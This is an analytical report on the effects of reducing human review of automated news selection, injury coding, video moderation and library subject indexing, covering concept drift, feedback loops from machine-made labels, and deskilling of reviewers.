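In 2014 Facebook introduced Trending, a list of subjects that many of its users were discussing. Software found the subjects, and contract editors decided which ones were real news and wrote a short description of each. In May 2016 the website Gizmodo reported a former editor's claim that the editors had suppressed conservative news. Facebook said it had found no evidence of systematic bias.

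On Friday 26 August 2016, Facebook dismissed its Trending editors. It replaced their descriptions with a keyword and the number of people discussing it, and let software choose the article shown with each topic. By Monday, Trending was promoting a false report that Fox News had dismissed the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton.

Facebook had changed who reviewed the subjects and what they had to decide, but it had not ended human review. Some people still confirmed that each subject concerned a current event. Facebook said that these reviewers had accepted the Kelly story because they thought it was real, so software alone did not cause the error. The reviewers removed the story after a second look.

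The change in the task may have mattered most. To write a description, an editor had to find out what had happened, usually by reading an article and perhaps looking for the same news elsewhere. Many people were in fact writing about Megyn Kelly, and someone approving her name as a keyword needed to check only that.

*Washington Post* reporters then logged every story that trended on four accounts on working days between 31 August and 22 September. They found five false stories and three others that were seriously inaccurate, so the Kelly report was not an isolated mistake. But they had no comparable log from when the editors were there. The editors may also have let false stories through, and the US election campaign may have put more of them in circulation.

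### Microsoft's MSN editors

Microsoft's MSN website republishes stories from other news organisations. At the end of May 2020, Microsoft told dozens of editors in the United States and Britain that it would not renew their contracts. The editors selected stories for MSN's home pages and edited headlines and pictures. Software was to take over much of this work.

About a week later, MSN carried a story in which Jade Thirlwall of the pop group Little Mix described her experiences of racism, but the picture showed her bandmate Leigh-Anne Pinnock. Both women are mixed-race, and Thirlwall complained publicly that people often confused them.

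Microsoft replaced the picture. It later said that it had been testing a feature that used a picture other than the first one in the original article, and that this feature had put Pinnock's picture beside a headline about Thirlwall. It also said that its software had not mistaken one woman for the other. If so, the software matched a picture to a headline without checking who was in it, and better face recognition would have helped only if Microsoft had added such a check.

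The timing also makes this weak evidence about removing editors. The contracts ran until the end of June, so many of the editors were still working out their notice when the mistake appeared, and their absence cannot have caused it. MSN's software could already publish some stories without anyone's approval, and staff could only delete or correct them afterwards.

### What a study of news selection would have measured

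These two incidents cannot show whether quality fell, or by how much. Both mistakes became famous partly because they came so soon after the dismissals. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes the editors had made or prevented.

Choosing news also differs from labelling it because someone has to judge whether a story is true. Software could have given the false report about Kelly the labels *Fox News* and *Television presenters* and scored 100% for precision, since the report was about those subjects. Reuters' editors checked whether labels suited stories by the agency's own journalists, so they had little reason to check for hoaxes. The 79% from Reuters is therefore no basis for predicting what happens when a platform stops checking stories from anywhere on the internet, and the Kelly report is not evidence about subject indexing.

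A before-and-after comparison would have been hard to interpret in 2016 because the news was changing with the election campaign. Facebook could have avoided this problem by keeping the editors' version of Trending for a random group of users for a few months and showing everyone else the new version. Fact-checkers could then have judged a random sample of topics from each version without knowing which version each topic came from. If false stories made up 0.5% of topics with editors and 1.5% without, they would have needed about 1,500 topics from each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

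They would also have had to examine what each version left out. A cautious editor can keep the share of false stories low by rejecting true ones or by waiting until other outlets confirm them. In May 2016 the former editor complained about stories that never appeared, so a study of published subjects alone could not have tested that complaint.

The number of mistakes is also a poor measure of harm in news. A false story that stays up for eight hours and reaches ten million people does more damage than one that stays up for ten minutes and reaches a few thousand, so the study would have needed to record how many people saw each error and how long it lasted. For MSN, it would also have needed to distinguish dull or irrelevant pictures from pictures of the wrong person in a story about racism.

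Facebook could have run a simpler test before dismissing anyone. For a few weeks, it could have given the same list of subjects to the editors and the reviewers who would replace them, published only the editors' choices, and counted the false stories each group accepted.

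## Injury coding in official statistics and video moderation in 2020

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics moved most of its injury coding from people to software over about five years, and it measured the accuracy of both. YouTube cut human review abruptly in March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. Wrongful removals rose sharply, but YouTube had also decided to let its software remove more videos, so its figures reflect both changes.

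### How the Bureau introduced automatic coding

Every year the Bureau collects between 200,000 and 300,000 short descriptions of work injuries and illnesses from a sample of US employers. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a registered nurse who strained her lower back catching a patient. The Bureau would code the occupation as registered nurse, the nature of the injury as strain, the part of the body as lower back, the event as overexertion in catching, and the source as patient. A sixth code records a secondary source, if there is one.

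People coded every case until survey year 2014, according to *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods. The work was slow, and staff in different regions coded cases differently. Oh (2024) reports in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* that two experts coding the same description agreed only about 70% of the time.

The Bureau at first used software only to review codes. In 2014 it let the software assign about a quarter of the occupation codes and nothing else, then added the other types one or two at a time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, last updated in April 2025, gives these shares:

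| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
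| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

The Bureau's table includes no explanation for the falls in 2020 and 2023. In 2023 the figures for the five injury codes fell, but the figure for occupation rose. Injuries and occupations use different classifications, so a revised injury classification would produce this pattern. In 2017 Measure expected new versions of both classifications within a few years, and warned that the Bureau might have to code by hand again until it had enough new examples for training. In 2020 the figures for all six types of code fell. Covid-19 cases may have been unlike anything in the training data, or the Bureau may have changed the occupation codes.

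Measure notes that in the data up to 2015, staff reviewed the codes that software had assigned, and regional and national offices carried out further checks. So the Bureau at first used software to choose codes but kept human reviewers, as the National Library of Medicine did in its software-first journals. Neither Measure nor Oh says how long staff kept reviewing every automatic code, so the table can't be used to measure a level drop.

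### Sending uncertain cases to people

For each type of code, the software estimates the probability of each possible code and picks the most probable one. The Bureau accepts that code only if its probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, a person codes the case.

In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a talk given five years into the project, Measure explains how to choose the threshold. The Bureau had 1,000 cases for which experts had agreed on the right codes. It could test each threshold between 0 and 100% on these cases, using the software's codes above the threshold and the human codes below it, and choose the one that gave the most correct codes.

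Suppose the software codes 100 descriptions. It codes 80 with high confidence and gets 76 of them right, but it gets only 6 of the other 20 right. If people coded those 20 instead and got 10 right, the total correct would rise from 82 to 86. The gain depends on people doing better than the software on the low-confidence cases, which are often hard for people too.

The Bureau's staff chose the right event code only about half the time, so a high threshold can make the results worse. If the software gives an event code a probability of 60%, passing the case to a person will usually lower the chance of a correct code, unless people find that kind of case easy.

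The method also needs accurate probabilities, so that codes given an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Measure reported that this was roughly true. The probabilities could become less accurate if a new kind of injury appeared, and Measure advised moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. The German National Library also uses confidence scores, but it drops low-scoring labels instead of passing them to a person.

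### People and software against the experts

To build the set of 1,000 cases, the Bureau drew a random sample from the 2011 survey and hid the original codes. Three experts in different regions coded each case from scratch without consulting one another, and specialists in the national office settled their disagreements. Each case has one right code of each type, so a single figure, accuracy, can replace precision and recall:

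| Type of code | People | Earlier software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Body part | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | No model | 85.0% |

The human figures are for the full manual process of 2011, including automatic consistency checks and review by state and national offices. After these steps, an average of 1.7 of the six codes on each case were still wrong, compared with 1.1 for the network.

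This is stronger evidence than most of the library tests provide. The experts coded every case without seeing the earlier codes, so the test could reveal mistakes that the software and the original coders shared, which the National Library of Medicine's adjudication of 185 articles could not do.

The software could outperform the people it learned from because, like MEDLINE's neural network, it tends to choose what most of them would choose. If seven coders in ten choose the right code for a job title and the other three each choose something else, the software will be right.

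Many of the wrong codes were still in the right broad category. When Measure counted only the first two digits of each code, which give that category, people got 83% of occupations right and the network got 90%. At this level the earlier software was slightly worse than people on events (81.4% against 82.1%) and sources (77.1% against 78.7%). The Bureau had waited until 2016 to automate event and source coding, and these scores suggest its caution was sensible.

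Accuracy was much lower for rare codes than for common ones. Measure also calculated F1 for each code and averaged the results, so that a rare occupation counted as much as a common one. By this average, the network scored 56% for occupation and people scored 46%. Counts of an unusual job or injury could therefore be poor even though most codes were right.

The test also gives little evidence about how error rates change over time, because its cases came from 2011 and the models trained on cases from 2011 to 2015. It compared people alone with software alone, but the Bureau published a mixture of codes from both, and Measure does not report how accurate that mixture was.

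The neural network improved on the earlier software mainly by using more of the information in the text. The earlier models treated a description as an unordered collection of words, word pairs and fragments of words. The network builds up each word from its letters, which helps with misspellings such as "lansaper" for "landscaper". It then processes the words in order, so it can distinguish a man who fell on a car from a car that fell on a man. A single network produces all six codes, and for each one it gives more weight to the words that matter, such as "strained" for the nature of the injury.

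According to Oh, the Bureau used this kind of network from 2018 to 2020. In 2021 it switched to a model trained first on a large body of general text and then on injury descriptions. The share of event codes assigned automatically rose from 73% in 2019 to 95% in 2021. Oh gives no accuracy figures for the newer model. The increase is weak evidence of accuracy, because an agency can also raise the share by lowering the threshold for automatic coding.

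### YouTube reduces human review

YouTube's software normally finds videos that may break the rules, and people decide whether to remove them. YouTube reported in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that these reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, when it was removing about six million. The software's main weakness was false alarms, which reviewers were there to stop, whereas the MEDLINE software mainly missed labels, which reviewers seldom added.

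On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced in a help page update that software would take over some of its reviewers' work (YouTube, 2020). The company expected the software to remove some acceptable videos by mistake, and said in a blog post that appeals would take longer.

With fewer reviewers, YouTube could have limited removals to the number of videos they could check. It said this would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It instead let the software remove more videos, knowing that many would get no human review and that some would be acceptable.

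The two percentages in the table are calculated from the counts. The figures for late 2019 come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). Those for the first half of 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, except the exact number of appeals, which comes from MyJoyOnline. The next row comes from Google (2022), a post by two YouTube executives. The last row comes from Google's *Transparency Report* and appears to cover the final quarter of 2024.

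| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Share of appeals | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.40% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.67% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | 161,000 | 49% | 1.41% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 0.52% |
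| October–December 2024 | 9.5 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 0.76% |

In the first full quarter with fewer reviewers, removals rose by 87% and reinstatements almost quadrupled. YouTube, however, wrote in its own post that removals had more than doubled.

The quarters are not perfectly comparable. The first quarter of 2020 includes two weeks of the new arrangement. Uploaders have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements in one quarter concern videos that YouTube removed in the previous quarter. The figures for late 2019 are the ones Google first published. Google revised them in June 2020, partly because it had counted appeals against age restrictions and other actions, according to its log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

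### Appeals as a measure of error

Half of the appeals succeeded in the second quarter of 2020, but that share almost certainly overstates how often removals were wrong. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, while someone who uploads spam by the thousand may not bother.

The share of removed videos that were reinstated understates the share that were wrongly removed, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. In that quarter, 1.41% of removed videos were reinstated. If the people who decide appeals make no mistakes, this figure equals the share of removals that were wrong multiplied by the share of wrong removals that owners appealed. If owners appealed half of the wrong removals, 2.8% of all removals were wrong, or about 320,000 videos. If they appealed a tenth, 14% were wrong, or about 1.6 million.

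The share of owners who appeal can also change. YouTube issued no strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. YouTube can remove a channel after three strikes, so owners who received none had less reason to appeal. Wrongful removals may therefore have increased more than reinstatements did.

Between early 2020 and late 2024, the share of appeals that succeeded fell from 25% to 15%, while reinstatements rose slightly, from 0.67% to 0.76% of removals. The lower success rate may not mean that removals had become more accurate. Owners appealed against 5% of removals in late 2024, up from 3%, and if many of the additional appeals were weak, the success rate would fall even with no change in accuracy.

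Appeals also don't cover harmful videos that stay online. YouTube has a better measure for these, in which reviewers judge a sample of views and estimate what share went to videos that break the rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, this share was 0.17–0.20% in the first quarter of 2020, 0.18–0.21% in the second, and 0.15–0.17% in the third. The first two ranges overlap, so about the same share of views went to harmful videos after the cut in human review as before it.

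YouTube could have taken a similar sample of the videos it removed. By rechecking 1,000 of them, chosen at random, reviewers could easily have distinguished an error rate of 3% from one of 14%.

### Fewer reviewers and a lower threshold

YouTube had fewer people check the software's decisions and, at the same time, accepted less certain decisions than before. Both changes increase wrongful removals, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

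In a hypothetical example, the software flags 200 videos. It is confident about 100, of which 95 break the rules, and unsure about the other 100, of which 60 do. Perfect reviewers would remove the 155 that break the rules. Without reviewers, YouTube could remove only the 100 videos the software is confident about, which would take down 5 acceptable videos and leave 60 harmful ones online. Or it could remove all 200, which would take down every harmful video but also 45 acceptable ones. Wrongful removals would be 5% of removals with the stricter threshold and 22.5% with the looser one, even though both options use the same software and no reviewers.

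YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little, especially in violent extremism and child safety. It said that it had knowingly accepted lower accuracy in these areas and that removals there had more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and other innocent videos that might endanger children. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that child safety accounted for 3.8 million removals. If that category tripled on its own, it produced about 2.5 million of the 5.3 million additional removals. A large part of the increase therefore probably came from areas where YouTube had chosen to over-remove.

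By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that machines could not be as precise as people (Tubefilter, 2020). *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's report that only some of the 10,000-strong team had been offline. The figures for that spring therefore show the effect of reducing human review, and ending it completely might have had a worse effect.

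In 2022 the company said that for most kinds of content, software only flagged videos, and a person reviewed them before YouTube acted. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* describes one exception, in which software removes new copies of videos that people have already reviewed. Software is very likely to be right about these copies, so the rule resembles the Bureau's threshold.

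### Why the two withdrawals went differently

The Bureau could compare the software with people after each step before going further. YouTube had to act within days, and published its first full quarter of results in August, five months after the change. An injury description can also wait weeks for a coder without harming anyone, whereas a violent video can reach a large audience while it waits for a reviewer. The Bureau could send a case to a person when its software was unsure, but YouTube had too few people available to do that.

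YouTube could make a video harder to find instead of removing it or leaving it alone. In March 2020 it said it might keep some unreviewed videos out of search results, recommendations and the home page. This limits the harm from a bad video and harms the owner of a good one less than removal would. The company did not report how many videos it treated this way.

The errors also have different effects. A wrong injury code moves a case from one category to another. If the software codes 500 strains as fractures and 500 fractures as strains, the national totals are still right, although studies of individual cases would suffer. Errors that mostly go in one direction do distort the totals. On YouTube, wrongly removing one video does not make up for leaving a harmful one online. YouTube judged leaving harmful videos online to be the worse mistake, which is a defensible reason for a lower removal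 threshold, but this choice harmed people whose acceptable videos were removed.

Both organisations could undo many of their errors. The Bureau can recode a description as long as it keeps the text. YouTube can restore a video, but a topical video will have lost the audience it would have had in its first few days. YouTube also restores videos mainly when someone appeals. It told Axios that 42% of the videos it removed that spring had never been viewed, so many owners may have lost little and never complained.

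Restoring human review requires people who can still do the work. YouTube had sent its reviewers home without dismissing them all, so it could bring them back within six months. The Bureau needed its coders again in 2020, when the share of codes left to people rose from about 15% to 34%. If it had let them go the year before, it would have had to publish late or publish codes that the software had assigned with low confidence.

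## How errors build up when human labelling stops

Software that labels documents well when human review ends can do worse a few years later, even if the software hasn't changed. The vocabulary gains new labels and the subjects and wording of documents change, but the software still labels documents the way the people who produced its training data did. If developers then train its successor on its output, some of its mistakes carry over. New human labels can counter each of these problems, so how much errors build up depends partly on whether people still label some documents.

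### New headings without examples

An indexer can use a new MeSH heading after reading its definition, but a neural network needs many examples of articles with and without it. Staff of the National Library of Medicine acknowledged in February 2024 that they could no longer supply these examples, because the library no longer indexed large numbers of articles by hand.

The older rule-based software, MTIA, handled new headings better. Once staff added a heading and its synonyms to the dictionary, existing rules for its group, such as proteins, applied to it immediately. MTIX, the neural network that replaced MTIA in 2024, assigned better labels overall but made the library more dependent on human labelling, most of which had ended two years earlier.

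Two of the three models inside MTIX take the name of a possible heading as input along with the article, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024). In principle, they might recognise a new heading from its wording alone. The library assigned new headings by matching words instead of relying on this. It called this temporary system "MTIA-lite" in its slides (National Library of Medicine, 2024).

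Word matching works if authors use the heading's name or a synonym the library lists. The headings for 2026 include *Semaglutide*, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, and *Cognitive Enhancement*. An article about semaglutide will almost always name the drug, but a study of students who take stimulants before exams may never use the words "cognitive enhancement".

The library does not usually add new headings to old records, as the MSK Library at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre warns its users. So a heading for a new concept starts with no examples, even if many earlier articles discussed the subject.

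### Retraining in 2026

In January 2026 the library was retraining MTIX on that year's vocabulary. For two to three months, MTIX would still assign some 2025 headings, and the library would update those records afterwards, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026). Someone searching with a new heading that February could have missed recent articles, though the later update should have made at least some of them findable under that heading.

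The difficulty of retraining depends on what has changed. The publication type *Congress* became *Conference Proceedings*, so staff could relabel the old examples and reuse them. The library discontinued *Clinical Conference*, so the software only had to stop assigning it. *Evidence Synthesis* was new, so a person or software had to decide which existing articles were examples of it.

The notice doesn't explain how the library did this. In 2024 staff planned to experiment with ways of generating examples, possibly using other AI. In July 2025 the National Library of Medicine's *Use of MeSH in Indexing* page still said that MTIX was trained on articles published between 2007 and 2022, so either the page was out of date or the library had not yet added newer examples. The 2026 review by Giustini and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because its account of new headings relies on the library's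 2024 announcement.

The library still has people who could label examples. Its indexers help to refine MTIX and expand MeSH, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Controlled Vocabulary Services Program* page. The National Library of Medicine (2026) counted 160 new headings that year. If each needed 200 articles, which is only a guess, people would have to read 32,000 articles, equal to 2.5% of the number added to MEDLINE in 2023. At the 2016 cost of $9.40 an article, this would cost about $300,000.

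Choosing the articles would be harder than paying for them. Word matching could easily find candidates, but only those that use the expected words. A network trained on these candidates would learn little about the articles that word matching misses, which are the ones it most needs training on.

### A model of vocabulary turnover

A simple model with illustrative inputs shows how much this could matter. Suppose the software finds 72% of the correct labels when it has examples to learn from, and word matching finds 49% when there are no examples. These were the overall recall figures for MTIX and MTIA, although word matching may do better or worse on new headings. Suppose also that editors replace 5% of the vocabulary each year, and that documents need the new labels as often as they needed the old ones.

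After *t* years, a share 0.95ᵗ of the labels that documents need are ones the software has examples of. Overall recall is then:

0.72 × 0.95ᵗ + 0.49 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ)

After one year, recall is 70.9%. After five years, 22.6% of the labels are new to the software and recall is 66.8%. If people instead label enough examples each year and developers retrain the software before the next change, only the latest year's labels lack examples. Recall then stays at 70.9%, which by the fifth year is about four points higher than it would be without the newly labelled examples.

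The result depends heavily on how fast the vocabulary changes and whether word matching is available:

| Vocabulary replaced each year | Recall after five years with fresh labels | Without fresh labels, but with word matching | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% | 70.2% |
| 5% | 70.9% | 66.8% | 55.7% |
| 10% | 69.7% | 62.6% | 42.5% |

MeSH is close to the top row. A copy of the 2026 vocabulary from the software project Cultural Cartography has 31,110 headings, so the 160 new ones were about 0.5%. At that rate, new headings hardly affect average recall, and a library that tracked only the average could reasonably decide that fresh labels weren't worth the money.

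However, the loss is concentrated in the new subjects. Under the same assumptions, someone searching with a five-year-old heading that the software never learned would find 49% of the relevant articles, compared with 72% for an older heading. Some new headings, such as one for a new epidemic disease, may also belong on far more articles than the average heading, so 0.5% of the vocabulary could account for several per cent of the labels that articles need.

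The model holds recall on the old labels at 72%, but that recall could fall too if authors start writing about familiar subjects in different ways.

### When the documents change

Concept drift means that words and labels no longer occur together as they did in the training data. *Fusion Architectures for Automatic Subject Indexing under Concept Drift*, by Toepfer and Seifert, describes it as a difference in the joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*) between the training data and new documents, where *x* is the words of a document and *y* is its labels. Machine learning normally assumes that this probability is about the same in both.

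The documents, *p*(*x*), can change, as when economists write more about online advertising. The right labels for the same words, *p*(*y*|*x*), can also change, as when a library revises its indexing rules. Either change can cause error drift, but does not always do so. For example, authors can adopt new words without reducing label quality if the old words still identify the subject.

Toepfer and Seifert tested this on 20,195 economics publications from the ZBW, the German economics library, using only titles and authors' keywords. One method learned from human labels, another matched words against the vocabulary, and a third combined the labels from both. They trained and tested the methods in three ways:

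- They split the publications at random, so that the training and test sets were alike.
- They removed every publication with a label from one subject area, such as marketing, from the training data, then tested on those publications.
- They did the same with one series of working papers at a time.

| F1 against human labels | Learning method | Word matching | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 39% | 33% | 45% |
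| Unseen subject area | 27% | 30% | 37% |
| Unseen series | 39% | 31% | 45% |

The learning method was better than word matching on familiar subjects but worse on unfamiliar ones. Its recall fell from 32% to 20%, and its F1 was zero on labels from the missing subject area. A shortage of training data can't explain this, because the training sets were slightly larger in the tests on unseen areas than in the random split. The combined method also got worse but remained the best of the three.

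In a later trial, six indexers rated the labels that four methods suggested for 454 publications nobody had indexed with this vocabulary. The two word-matching methods both suggested 409 labels that the indexers considered really helpful and that neither learning method found, about a fifth of all the really helpful labels. This supports keeping word matching alongside a learning model, as the German National Library does.

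These tests simulated drift by withholding data, so they don't measure how quickly drift happens. Losing every example from a subject area is much more severe than one year's change in a vocabulary. The results for unseen series suggest that documents from a new source may not cause much trouble if their subjects are familiar.

Toepfer and Seifert also compared publications that the ZBW's indexers had labelled with ones they had not. Words such as "brand", "loyalty" and "supply chain" were rare in the labelled publications and common in the others. This difference may reflect the indexers' preferences as well as the passage of time. If so, from the software's first day, a test on the publications that people chose to label would overstate how well it did on the rest, and the fall in quality would be a level drop.

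Toepfer and Seifert (2018) explain in *Content-Based Quality Estimation for Automatic Subject Indexing of Short Texts* that missing subjects are hard to notice. Their example is a title about the expected effects of Brexit on European law. A model that had never encountered the word "Brexit" could assign a label for European law with high confidence and give no sign that it had missed half the subject. An organisation that sends only low-confidence labels to a person would not catch this omission. Toepfer and Seifert therefore estimated recall for the whole record, using clues such as the number of unfamiliar words.

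### Old indexing habits

Kasprzik reported in a 2022 talk that the ZBW's software overused "theory" and "USA", the labels that human indexers had used most (on 27% and 16% of publications).

A common label needs little evidence to seem probable. Suppose the words in a title double the odds of whatever label they point to. The label "theory", which indexers used on 27% of publications, rises to a probability of 43%, while a label they used on 1% rises only to 2%. If the software assigns every label above 40%, it will add "theory" to all publications with titles that point to it, although indexers would have used it on fewer than half of them.

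The ZBW added two filters. One blocks "USA" unless the text contains "USA", "US" or "United States". The other blocks "theory" when the software has found the label for a specific theory, using a list the indexers drew up. The country filter can block a correct label, because a study of wages in California may not mention the United States. Both filters depended on reviewers who noticed the pattern and could say which labels to use instead.

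MTIX has similar tendencies. The National Library of Medicine says that the network generally assigns the most specific heading available, but may assign a broader one because it occurs more often. This could become a bigger problem as a subject develops. If most articles in the training data were about a disease in general and most new ones are about a recently identified subtype, the network may still assign the general heading.

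Changing the software can also change how often a heading is assigned. A user told the National Library of Medicine in 2024 that the headings *United Kingdom* and *Sensitivity and Specificity* had become much less common when automated indexing began. The library had not formally analysed such changes, but expected MTIX to assign headings more like recent human indexers had. The number of articles with a heading could therefore fall in 2022 and rise in 2024 without any change in research, which could mislead anyone who uses these counts to follow trends in medicine.

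Giustini and colleagues argue that the library's software has inherited and amplified biases, including a tendency to favour the check tag *Male* over *Female*. The study they cite for this tendency tested an early rule-based version on only twenty articles, so it is weak evidence about what a neural network has learned.

### Training on machine-made labels

The easiest way to get recent training examples is to use the labels that the current software has assigned. This creates a feedback loop in which developers train each new version on labels assigned by the previous one.

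Software trained on an older program's output can stop assigning a label that the older program missed only half the time. Suppose indexers would give a label to 80% of articles with a certain kind of abstract, and the software assigns any label that it estimates to be more than 50% probable. If the software is trained on the indexers' records, it assigns the label to all these articles. But if it is trained on the output of an older program that missed half the correct labels, roughly as MTIA did, the label appears on only 40% of these articles in the training data, so the new software never assigns it.

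Mixing in human-labelled records can prevent this. In the same example, the label appears on more than 50% of the training articles as long as people labelled more than a quarter of them. An organisation might therefore add machine-labelled records for several years without noticing any harm, then lose a label when the human share falls below a quarter.

If the old software occasionally adds a wrong label at random, the new software usually won't learn it, because most similar articles don't have that label. But if the old software makes the same mistake every time, as MTIA sometimes did with words such as "apple", nothing in the training data distinguishes the mistake from a correct label.

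This supports the library's decision to train MTIX only on articles that people had indexed. The disadvantage is that those records get older. By April 2025, the three-year window the library had once used for yearly retraining would have contained almost no records indexed entirely by people.

Most labels on curated records still come from the software, even though a person has reviewed them. *Characterizing curation*, the 2026 talk on changes to MEDLINE records, followed 25,439 records and found that 1,084 had changed from automated to curated. The labels had changed in only 23% of these. Some of the others were presumably correct already, but curators generally didn't add missing labels outside a narrow set. A network trained on curated records could therefore still learn to leave out labels the old one had missed.

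Even labels from human indexers are not fully independent of software. Software has suggested labels to indexers since 2002, and according to Giustini and colleagues, indexers used 70–80% of its ten highest-ranked suggestions. This may only mean that the suggestions were good, but if indexers sometimes accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves, MTIX learned some of the old software's tendencies from records counted as human-labelled. The same could happen at the ZBW, where indexers can add a suggested label with one click.

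A classifier can learn more from examples made by a different system than from its own output. A large language model may have been trained on text about a new drug, for instance, so its labels could contain information that the classifier's old training data lacked. It may also make different mistakes from the classifier. In D'Souza and colleagues' benchmark of library records, the more accurate system had learned from both human labels and examples written by language models, which shows that a classifier can use machine-made examples and still perform well. But the benchmark compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those examples. The developers also didn't train a second generation on the system's output, which is when a feedback loop would begin.

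### Evidence of drift over time

To measure error drift, an organisation would have to keep the same software, leave its output unreviewed, and apply the same test to new documents several years apart. Few of the organisations that reduced human labelling have done anything close to this:

| Organisation | Measured at different times | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| German National Library, first software | Wrong labels: 22% in 2016 and in 2020 | Little that is known |
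| German National Library, Annif | Wrong labels: 9% in 2020, 10% in a later test | Methods and training data |
| ZBW | Expert ratings in 2019 and 2020 | Methods |
| MEDLINE | Human studies among records removed as animal research: 4.2% for 2021–2022, 1.1% for late 2024 | The software |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Share of codes assigned automatically, 2014–2023 | Software and probably the classifications |
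| YouTube | Videos reinstated each quarter | Reviewers, removal policy and appeals |

The German National Library's first software comes closest to a proper test, and it showed no sign of drift over four years. But it assigned labels mainly by matching words, so it had few learned associations to go out of date. The result is therefore weak evidence about software that depends on labelled examples. Annif does depend on them, and its share of wrong labels also hardly changed, but the library retrains it several times a year with new human labels. Its results therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if those labels stopped. Neither pair of figures includes missing labels, which a new subject is more likely to cause than wrong labels.

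Some of the other evidence, such as Reuters' counts from 1997 and the study of missing concepts by Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, covers only one period. It can help estimate a one-time drop in quality, but it can't show whether errors were becoming more common.

In 2024 the National Library of Medicine planned to continue evaluating MTIX but had not decided how large a decline would lead it to act. Alex Sticco, who led the work, said this was because the library did not expect performance to decline. That expectation would be reasonable if new articles resembled old ones, but the library's main test used only old articles. Giustini and colleagues reviewed 64 publications about the library's indexing software and listed changes over time as a subject that needed research.

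The clearest sign of a changing vocabulary is the 2023 fall in automatic injury coding at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which probably followed a revision of the classification. The Bureau had kept staff who could code the remaining cases, so they coded more cases themselves instead of leaving them to software that had too few examples of the new codes.

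## Loss of skill among reviewers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could return to hand coding in 2023 only because its coders still knew the work. People who only check a machine's output, or no longer see it at all, may lose that ability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But operators who seldom run the plant by hand get worse at it, and they have to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still rely on what they learned before automation, experience that later operators won't have.

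### Three processes called deskilling

Deskilling is a decline in people's ability to do or check a task after a machine takes over part of it. People also use the word for automation bias, which can affect reviewers who have lost no ability at all, and for a failure to train newcomers. Each process would show up in different data:

| Process | What happens | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
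| Automation bias | Reviewers accept suggestions they would have rejected if working alone | The share of deliberately planted errors they let through |
| Loss of practice | People who could once do the task alone get worse at it | The same people's unaided scores before and after automation |
| Missing successors | Newcomers never learn to do the task alone | Unaided scores of people trained before and after automation, at the same length of service |

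Automation bias and loss of skill also need different remedies. An organisation can stop automation bias by hiding the suggestions until the reviewer has made a first choice. Lost skill takes longer to restore, and an organisation that has trained no successors may have nobody left to teach new reviewers.

### What indexers did with suggested labels

The National Library of Medicine tried two ways of giving its indexers suggestions. In 1997 it put the software's labels straight into the record. The indexers corrected these much as they would revise a novice's work, and found this an extra burden. In a 2002 experiment, the library instead showed the suggestions in a separate list and let indexers pick the ones they wanted.

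Ten volunteers, whose experience ranged from less than two years to more than twenty, indexed 272 articles this way. They were clearly not accepting whatever the software offered. Of the 7,216 headings it suggested, 2,099 (29%) appeared in the finished records. Those made up 55% of all the headings the volunteers assigned, and they found the rest without the software's help.

The volunteers did notice that the suggestions influenced them somewhat. One wrote, "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed." Misleading suggestions were among their main complaints. After each article, they had to explain why they had rejected some of the top suggestions, and four of them then changed their indexing of five articles. They may have spotted real omissions, or seeing the same suggestions again may have made them less willing to reject them.

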